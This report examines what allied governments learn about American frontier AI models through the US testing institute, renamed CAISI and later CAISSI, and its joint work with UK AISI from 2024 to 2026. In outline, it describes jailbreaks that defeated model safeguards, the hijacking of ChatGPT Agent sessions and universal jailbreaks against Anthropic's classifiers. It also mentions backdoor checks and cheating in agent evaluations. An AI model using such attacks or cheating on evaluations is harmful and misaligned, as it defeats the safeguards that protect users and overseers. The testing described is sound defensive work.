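# What allied governments learn about American frontier AI since the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI

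## How allied governments learned about American models before June 2025

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Outside China, nearly all of them come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government in London, Tokyo or Paris that wants to know what the next one can do has to learn it from those companies or from someone they have given access. In 2024 the companies gave access to two government bodies, one British and one American. The American one was the US AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, which the department turned into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

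The American lead comes largely from resources. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, the money to buy and power them, and engineers who have done it before, and American firms had these early. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described the British government's jurisdiction over the leading developers as "minimal". Foreign governments can study China's best models more easily, because their makers mostly publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can download and test them. But these models trail the American ones. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), measured the hacking skills of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about level with closed frontier models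 released four to seven months earlier.

### What only the developer knows

Before release, a closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls. Outsiders cannot query it and may not know that it exists. After release, a government can buy access like any other customer, but only to the version with safeguards on. If that version refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the government cannot tell whether the model would be able to explain it without the safeguards.

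For this reason, outside testers ask for access that customers never get. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists a "helpful only" version of the model (one without the training to refuse), the ability to switch safeguards off, and the means to train the model further on a chosen task. The institute also wanted to talk regularly with the company's evaluators and see their internal results.

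Testing also took time. UK AISI estimated that its lightest round of automated tests would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and the write-up. The deepest round, in which specialists attack the model and volunteers attempt risky tasks with its help, could take several weeks. A government that first gets access to a model on release day will therefore get results well after the public has the model. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it, is meant to avoid this delay.

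### Five information channels

An allied government can learn about an American model by five routes, which differ in what they carry and in who can shut them.

| Channel | What it carries | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Capability scores, the developer's own risk rating, safeguard weaknesses in outline; seldom anything before release day | The developer or institute that writes them |
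| Joint testing | Detailed scores, safeguard weaknesses and test methods, which two institutes compare before release | Either institute, or the developer |
| An ally's own access | Whatever its testers can find in the model, and a strong hint of the release date | The developer, of its own accord or at Washington's request |
| The Network | Test methods and common definitions of risk | Its member governments |
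| Intelligence partners | Classified findings, for example on how a hostile state might use a model | The agency that holds the secret |

Every ally can read the companies' public reports, but the companies decide how much to include. OpenAI (2024) published a system card for its o1 model that rated the model's risks on a four-step scale from low to critical. Under the company's rule, only a model rated medium or below after safeguards could be deployed. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, gives detailed scores for mathematics, coding and reading charts. On weapons and cyber risks, it says that the model stayed under the company's thresholds but gives no figures, so a foreign official could not learn from it how close the model had come to them.

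An ally with its own access can run the missing tests itself. It also learns that a release is probably near when a developer hands over a near-final model. UK AISI treated that knowledge as sensitive. It gave separate code names to each main company and each pre-deployment exercise, and allowed access only to staff named on lists.

The Network, which ten government institutes launched in November 2024, mainly shares methods. Inspect, the British testing software, also mainly provides methods. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* offered it to companies, academics and other governments. These methods are useful to an ally only if it has a model to test, and they don't help it get access to one before release.

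The intelligence route is the hardest to describe because governments do not publish what they share through it. The signals intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have exchanged material for decades, and in 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) became involved in model testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US institute, lists the NSA in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* as a member of a group formed that November, along with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. From then on, the American agencies had findings about frontier models that they could pass to their partners, but whether they did so is not public.

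### The US institute and its agreements

The US Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute on 1 November 2023, while Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and provide places to test them. The department also planned for it to work with "similar institutes in ally and partner nations", and named Britain's. The institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, which a later president could revoke. Its budget was also small, at around a tenth of the British institute's £100 million, according to TIME.

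On 1 April 2024 the UK and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) says that the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws and to contracts. An institute that receives a model under a confidentiality agreement can therefore pass on only what the developer allows. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* used warmer language about sharing "vital information" on models' capabilities and risks, but it too was a statement of intentions.

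In the first known exchange, UK AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and, according to Anthropic, shared its results with the US institute under the memorandum. The US institute had not yet announced an access agreement of its own with any developer, so it was learning about an unreleased American model from a foreign agency.

That changed on 29 August, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration" with UK AISI, the only foreign body the announcement mentions. Neither agreement was legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

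### The joint tests of late 2024

Sharing went furthest in two exercises that autumn, when the institutes had access to models before their public release. One was on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and the other was on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The joint test promised in the April memorandum was to be of a model already open to the public.

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. In their reports on Sonnet and o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the time they had only as "a limited period of access", without giving a number of days. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests, fixed any faults that might be limiting the model's performance, and then ran the full set. They had to repeat this process with o1 because the early version they received handled software tools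 badly. That version also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one, according to the o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts. Both companies received the findings before they released their models.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that in the US institute's tests, Sonnet solved 32.5 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best older model in the comparison. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them its own private ones, and Sonnet solved 36 per cent of those at "apprentice" level, against 29 per cent for the best comparison model. In biology, the US institute found that Sonnet scored well below human experts on most sets of questions, though with software tools it sometimes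 did better than them.

The most uncomfortable finding was that publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests. The British testers added jailbreaks of their own and also got past the safeguards routinely. Allies most need this kind of information before release, when the developer can still act on it. The o1 exercise covered cyber, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported that o1 performed largely on a par with earlier models in those areas, apart from three cryptography challenges that only o1 had solved.

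UK AISI withheld its biology findings both times, so the only public biology results were the American ones, which came from multiple-choice questions. It also withheld its private challenges. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) had explained that a developer or anyone else who knew the methods could manipulate the results. The American half of the work relied largely on public test sets, so any competent government could have repeated much of it once the models were on sale. The British half was harder to replace, and only the two institutes and the companies could know how its scores were produced.

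An outside reader could check little of what was published. For example, NIST's summary of the o1 test lists o1 as solving 36 per cent of the British apprentice-level hacking challenges and the best comparison model 46 per cent, but the full technical report lists both at 46 per cent. A government with only these two documents could not tell whether o1 was clearly weaker than an older model at this kind of hacking or level with it.

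The public reports also came late. The Sonnet report appeared on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 report appeared on 18 December, thirteen days after that model's release. UK AISI's list of its posts up to May 2025 includes no third report of this kind.

### The limits of the arrangement

No law required developers to share their models, and neither institute could delay a release. UK AISI described itself as "not a regulator". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still has no legal power to demand access.

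British access did not depend on the US institute either. It began in May 2023, before either institute existed, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to early access. According to TIME, British officials later asked for the model weights, but the companies refused outright, and the officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. TIME also reported that the companies agreed to keep no logs of the testing, which would run on their computers, because the British worried that a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to pass.

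Even then, developers shared their models unevenly. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed a report by Politico that only Google DeepMind had given Britain a model before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. By June two companies had done so, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hersey's (2024) understanding in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reported that by that November OpenAI had done so too, and that the institute had tested 16 models in its first year. TIME counted at least three frontier models that the institute had tested before launch. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, a test that became public only in January 2025, through TIME's unnamed sources. In May 2024 the institute had published results for several models but declined to name the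 models or their developers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

Other allies had far less access. Washington and London had both promised in April 2024 to build similar partnerships with other countries, and ten institutes had joined the Network by its first meeting, in San Francisco that November. Membership brought meetings and shared methods but no model to test, and no third government took part in the Sonnet or o1 exercises. As far as the public record shows, officials in Tokyo, Paris or Ottawa got the findings on o1 only when they were published online on 18 December 2024.

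## The new mandate of June 2025 and what became of the institute

The Trump administration publicly stated its view of AI regulation well before it changed the institute. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments that an overly restrictive approach would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

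On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the US institute, now CAISI, industry's main contact in government and gave it six duties. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. A week later NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would continue to operate inside NIST.

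Carvao (2025) read the new name as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue, but in support of the administration's light-touch approach to regulation. Each account fits some of the listed duties.

### What the institute kept, lost and gained

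Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had set out the institute's aims in May 2024. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gave it three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to develop and spread good practice, and to support the institutions and communities working on it. Set against those aims and the institute's work in 2024, Lutnick's list looks like this:

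| Role or duty from June 2025 | Nearest aim or practice in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's main contact in government for testing and research | Work with industry, civil society and international partners | Kept for industry; the other two dropped |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems | Guidelines on evaluations and on reducing risks | Kept, with security in place of safety |
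| Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept |
| Unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Tests for "potential and emerging risks" | Kept, but narrower |
| Assessment of adversaries' systems and of international competition | None stated | Added |
| Joint work with defence and intelligence agencies | An interagency taskforce, from November 2024 | Kept |
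| Opposition to burdensome foreign regulation; American dominance of standards | Cooperation with allied institutes | Replaced |

Lutnick's statement does not mention allies, and it mentions foreign governments only once, as a possible source of unwelcome regulation. Raimondo had named the British, Japanese, Canadian and Singaporean institutes and the European AI Office as collaborators. The June statement did not cancel the 2024 memorandum with Britain, and joint testing continued. But an ally that asked for American results could no longer cite a stated aim of the institute to support its request.

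In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new voluntary agreements between the institute and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). American testers could now expect to see models from more developers than in 2024, but allies benefit only if the institute shares its findings with them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the department took down the section of its website describing the agreements the same month, without explanation.

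Lutnick also kept the evaluations of national-security risks but put two limits on them. CAISI leads only the unclassified ones, and it must focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The first limit could help allies, because the institute can share an unclassified finding with Japan or Canada without going through an intelligence agency, if the developer agrees. The second limit leaves less to share. It is much harder to demonstrate that a future model might escape its developer's control than that a model can break into a practice network, and the older phrase "potential and emerging risks" fits that danger better. Under the new wording, an ally could expect to keep getting hacking and biology results but fewer early warnings.

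The words "such as" allow work outside the three named fields, and the institute has done some. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's web page under its current name, features a research post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

It is less clear whether the mandate covers safeguards, which the two institutes had tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lutnick's statement opens by referring to vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", but the duty that addresses vulnerabilities in detail covers only adversaries' systems. CAISI may therefore test American safeguards, but it has no specific instruction to do so.

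The duty to assess adversaries' systems was new and led to a series of public reports. The institute compares adversaries' models with American ones and looks for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, both of which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited in a letter to the White House. An assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, followed. Allies need these reports less than reports on American models because they can test the Chinese models themselves, as UK AISI did.

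For work with other agencies, CAISI already had the November 2024 taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. Its members jointly assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. Their fields include nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, which go well beyond the three examples in Lutnick's statement. In May 2026 NIST reported that TRAINS had kept growing under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies. Findings on such subjects are unlikely to be published, and if they reach allies at all, it is probably through intelligence partners.

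### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which described CAISI's work in more detail. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a January 2026 hearing, summarises the instructions. CAISI was to lead the evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and new kinds of security vulnerability. It was also to help respond to AI incidents, write technical standards for high-security data centres and collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects. The summary uses "foreign" rather than "adversary", so on its face this last task covers projects in allied countries too.

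Some of the plan's instructions were closer to the old institute's work than Lutnick's statement had been. The White House wanted CAISI to join research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its answers) and on methods for keeping AI systems under human control. Both areas of research address dangers that nobody can yet fully demonstrate.

The plan directs CAISI to, "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models, checking them for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. It has no matching instruction for American frontier models, though it does direct NIST and CAISI to publish guidelines that federal agencies could use to run their own evaluations. Allies could therefore expect published results on Chinese models, but only evaluation methods for American ones.

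In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the passage on national-security risks but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency decisions that followed.

### Whether the duty to resist regulation leads to withholding

The last duty on Lutnick's list, which has no counterpart in the 2024 aims, is for CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. Raimondo had also wanted to influence the rules, but together with partners that shared American values. The House committee's summary of Lutnick's instructions includes the dominance of standards but omits the opposition to foreign regulation.

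This duty gives the institute a reason to hold some findings back. Suppose its testers find that a new American model gives real help with making a biological weapon and that its safeguards fail within hours. A regulator in Brussels could cite their report to justify stricter testing under the European Union's AI Act. American officials would then have to call such rules unnecessary even though their own government's evidence supported them. Steptoe describes a similar path inside the United States, where CAISI cannot issue regulations but its evaluations could prompt other bodies to do so.

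A motive does not show that anyone withheld anything, however. An institute acting on this one would publish reassuring results, such as the 2024 finding that o1 was largely on a par with earlier models, because they help the American case against regulation. It would keep back the alarming ones. But in June 2026 the White House reportedly ordered a general pause in public reports on model reviews, which would hold back the reassuring results too.

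The timing also fits poorly, because the duty had existed for a year by then. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, linked the pause to the implementation of a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, did the same in his letter to the White House. The order, signed on 2 June, called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and let the director of the NSA decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd's letter discusses national security at length and does not mention foreign regulation.

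Senator Budd also argued that publishing serves American competitiveness, because open findings help American researchers and companies, and reports on the flaws of Chinese models help businesses avoid those models. CAISI's mandate to promote American AI therefore gives it reasons to publish as well as reasons to keep quiet. An institute may also withhold findings without such a mandate. UK AISI, which has no duty to resist regulation, withheld its biology findings from both joint reports in 2024.

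The best evidence for the inference is that the institute went on publishing about a Chinese competitor after the White House had reportedly stopped the institute's public reports. Its web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, a week after the Journal reported the pause. A wish to shield American companies from regulation would produce this pattern, but so would worry about revealing what American models can do in a cyberattack, or obedience to the Action Plan. Only more direct evidence could settle the matter, such as an instruction that gives foreign regulation as the reason, or a series of reports on American models of which only the reassuring ones were published. The public record shows neither. An ally still has to allow for the possibility of such shielding, so it cannot treat the lack of a published warning from a body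 with this duty as a sign that an American model is safe.

### Money and directors

The institute had little money for its longer list of tasks. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. With this it had to test the models of at least five American companies, assess Chinese ones, write guidelines and chair a taskforce of more than ten agencies. An ally that relied on American testing instead of building its own capacity was depending on the much less well funded of the two main institutes.

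Its leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, but Burns was out within days. Accounts differ on who removed Burns. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. A Commerce official said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic.

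MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report with a similar explanation, that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. The accounts are compatible if the White House made the decision and the department carried it out. Either way, the institute lost a director who had worked at both companies that signed its first testing agreements.

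Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took the post and left after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a department official says the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department's April statement had called Fall "the next Director" and set no time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but in November Raman was still doing both jobs. A foreign institute that wanted to agree terms for sharing results had faced three heads between April and July.

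### A second name and a closer tie to the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Existing legal definitions stayed the same, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Under the order, CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name by itself changed nothing for allies. The center's web page still lists the duties of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI", including opposition to foreign regulation.

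A change in who directs the staff may matter more to them. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, who heads the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost the job. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

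ABC News described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, and neither says how long the arrangement would last. Formally, the institute remained part of the Commerce Department.

Critics fear this will end the institute's independence. According to ABC News, they worry that the White House could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials could change or tone down the institute's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence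 and perhaps more money.

By November there was some evidence for each view. Reuters reported that the institute had gained a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, which supports the claim about prominence. The institute had not yet received more money. The June letter about the halt bears on its independence. Senator Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, whose department runs the institute, so he evidently thought the two White House officials could decide what it published.

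If that is right, an ally that wants American findings needs the agreement of both political officials in the White House and scientists at NIST. The political officials' word might carry more weight with other agencies. The ally would also find it harder to know whether the findings it received were complete.

Some members of Congress want to establish the institute in law. MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST. A statute would make it harder for a later secretary to give the institute a new purpose by press release, as Lutnick did in June 2025.

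## Joint testing and technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

Lutnick's list of June 2025 left out cooperation with allied institutes, but American and British testers kept examining the same companies' systems that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this testing on 12 September 2025. Because each company was describing tests of its own products, the accounts dwell on what the companies fixed, but they are still the fullest public record of what the two institutes did.

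### Tests of OpenAI and Anthropic systems in 2025

The institutes examined different subjects at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand the product's design, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker. But by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, they could take over the computer session it was using and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

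UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It began in May, before the US institute was renamed, and continued through the two releases in July and August. The British testers received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off selected protections so the testers could probe the remaining ones separately.

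The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its software, its rule enforcement and the training of some filters, and the testers then tested the safeguards again. UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing an attack that worked against the whole system would have triggered many warnings, and OpenAI would probably have banned them.

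Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers received early versions of the filters, models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, and documents on how the safeguards worked and where they were weak. They also saw the scores the filters gave each attempt. At critical times, the company and the testers were in touch daily.

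The testers found several ways past the filters, before and after release. Some were universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, and one jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards as a whole. When it published its account, it was still using the most recent jailbreak to improve them.

The June mandate did not make clear whether CAISI would test the safeguards of American models. Anthropic's account indicates that it did, since Opus 4.1 came out in August, two months after Lutnick's statement.

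It is harder to tell how much the two institutes learned from each other. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short notice of 25 September, describes CAISI's evaluations as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". Anthropic writes of stress-testing the filters "together", but under separate agreements with each institute, and it credits most findings to "government red-teamers" without naming their country. OpenAI describes two parallel projects. None of the three says whether UK AISI heard about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed them, or whether CAISI saw the British reports on biological safeguards. The 2024 reports were clearer on this point, because in them the institutes described how they interpreted their results together.

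The two institutes also published less than before. In 2024 they wrote joint technical reports with scores, but in September 2025 NIST issued three paragraphs and referred readers to the companies' posts, and UK AISI did much the same. An official in Tokyo or Ottawa could learn from the posts that the safeguards had had serious holes and that the companies had closed many of them, but not how often attacks still succeeded. Even so, the posts contained more about safeguards than the joint report on o1 did.

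The two institutes also gave different reasons for the work. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes, the first of which is "to better equip governments with an understanding of AI's risks". NIST presented CAISI's part as carrying out the AI Action Plan by protecting American companies from security threats, and its notice does not mention informing any government.

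### What the three agreements promise

On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed the first of three "technology prosperity deals". It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, and companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, the last of eight points on AI gives the two testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work towards best practice in standards and metrology (the science of measurement). The point also lists "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities, and exchanging talent between the Institutes".

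This wording does not guarantee Britain findings about any model. The closest provision is improving understanding of the most advanced models, which two institutes could do by comparing methods without exchanging results. The 2024 memorandum went further, with plans to share information and run a joint test, and it had already raised staff exchanges. The new text leaves that memorandum in place, because it states that it is not meant to affect existing agreements between the two governments.

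The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership, whereas the memorandum refers only to "advancing" it. A week later, NIST described the continuing work with UK AISI in almost exactly the memorandum's words, but left out the exchange of staff.

The agreement with Japan includes the refocusing in its text. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), signed in Tokyo on 28 October, provides for "advancing and refocusing the partnership" between CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute. It uses the same phrases about metrology and standards as the British text, but it refers to "advanced AI models and sector-specific applications" rather than the most advanced capabilities, and the stated purpose is "to drive continued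 AI adoption". It does not provide for the institutes to exchange staff. A Japanese official could cite it to ask for help in testing a hospital's AI system, but it would be a weak basis for requesting results on an unreleased model.

South Korea signed its agreement on 29 October, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* summarises the part on the institutes as "joint metrology and standards work" between CAISI and the AI Safety Institute of South Korea. Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that the Korean science ministry also announced more personnel exchanges, but as part of general scientific cooperation.

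None of the three agreements is binding. The British and Japanese texts both state this and commit neither side to spending money. *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that the two Asian deals were not legally binding. Either party to the British or Japanese agreement can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless the parties agree on another date.

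Japan's memorandum took effect on signature, but Britain's "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade deal whose general terms Britain and the United States had set out in May 2025. The clause tied everything in the British memorandum, including the point on the institutes, to talks about tariffs, beef and steel.

### The pause of the British agreement

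Trade talks still seemed to be going well at the start of December, when the British government told Parliament that the two sides had met in November to discuss tariffs, other trade barriers and digital matters (UK Parliament, *UK-US Trade*, 2025). Two weeks later British officials confirmed that the United States had paused the technology deal. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) relayed a New York Times report that American officials were frustrated with Britain's online safety rules, its digital services tax and its restrictions on food imports.

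The tax takes two per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* reported that it raises about £800 million a year from American technology companies and that the chancellor had recently confirmed it would stay. The article quoted a British official who called the pause "hardball negotiating". The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) also reported that the US wanted concessions outside the technology partnership.

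None of the reported reasons for the pause concerns model testing. The complaint about online safety rules resembles CAISI's duty to guard against foreign regulation of American technologies, but no report says the institute had any part in the pause.

British ministers avoided the word "suspended" in public. On 2 January 2026 Baroness Lloyd answered a question about what the pause meant for collaboration on AI (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). She expressed hope of "resuming work" quickly and gave examples of continuing cooperation in quantum research and fusion, but did not mention the institutes. On 14 January Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, confirmed in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the memorandum created no legal obligations. On 19 January a member asked him whether the deal was suspended. In his reply eight days later, also on Parallel Parliament,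 he again looked forward to "resuming work", which implies that at least some of it had stopped.

By late February the two governments were discussing timetables for the deal's joint projects, according to another of Narayan's answers on Parallel Parliament. The Financial Times reported that month that talks had restarted. The memorandum had provided for a ministerial working group within six months of taking effect. When a member asked in May how it was progressing, the government mentioned continuing talks between ministers but no working group, according to UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

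The dispute behind the pause worsened in August, when the Trump administration threatened a 100 per cent tariff over digital taxes and warned that this was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Britain's new government, under Andy Burnham, said it was willing to discuss the tax. At the end of October, Kirkwood described the deal's revival as only partial, with the arguments over the tax and online safety unresolved. By then the pause had affected the deal for more than ten months, and neither government had announced a full resumption.

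### Whether the institutes stopped working together

UK AISI's access to American models came from its own voluntary agreements with developers, so it did not depend on the deal, and it continued. In March 2026, with the deal still stalled, Narayan described UK AISI's work with leading developers in the present tense and said that it "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

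Cooperation between CAISI and the UK AISI is harder to trace. The best evidence that it continued is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which both institutes put their names to on 23 July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model only a week earlier. The institutes could hardly have agreed on tests, run them and settled on a common text in that time unless their staff were already in regular contact.

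The assessment was mainly about how Kimi K3 compared with the best American models at hacking:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (average) | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, for which the model achieved the most serious kind of attack | 0 | 20 (average) |

For this comparison the testers used closed American models with their safeguards disabled, so the joint work produced some information about American models that other allies could read. But the written findings give averages for the leading models instead of naming each one, and the network test used models that were already public. The assessment does not show that CAISI was still telling Britain about American models before their release, as it had in 2024.

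NIST's list of the institute's publications up to December 2026 includes no other joint evaluation with UK AISI after the 2025 work. The two institutes may have exchanged unpublished results throughout, or hardly any between December and July. The British government has not said which, although it could have done so when asked about AI collaboration in December.

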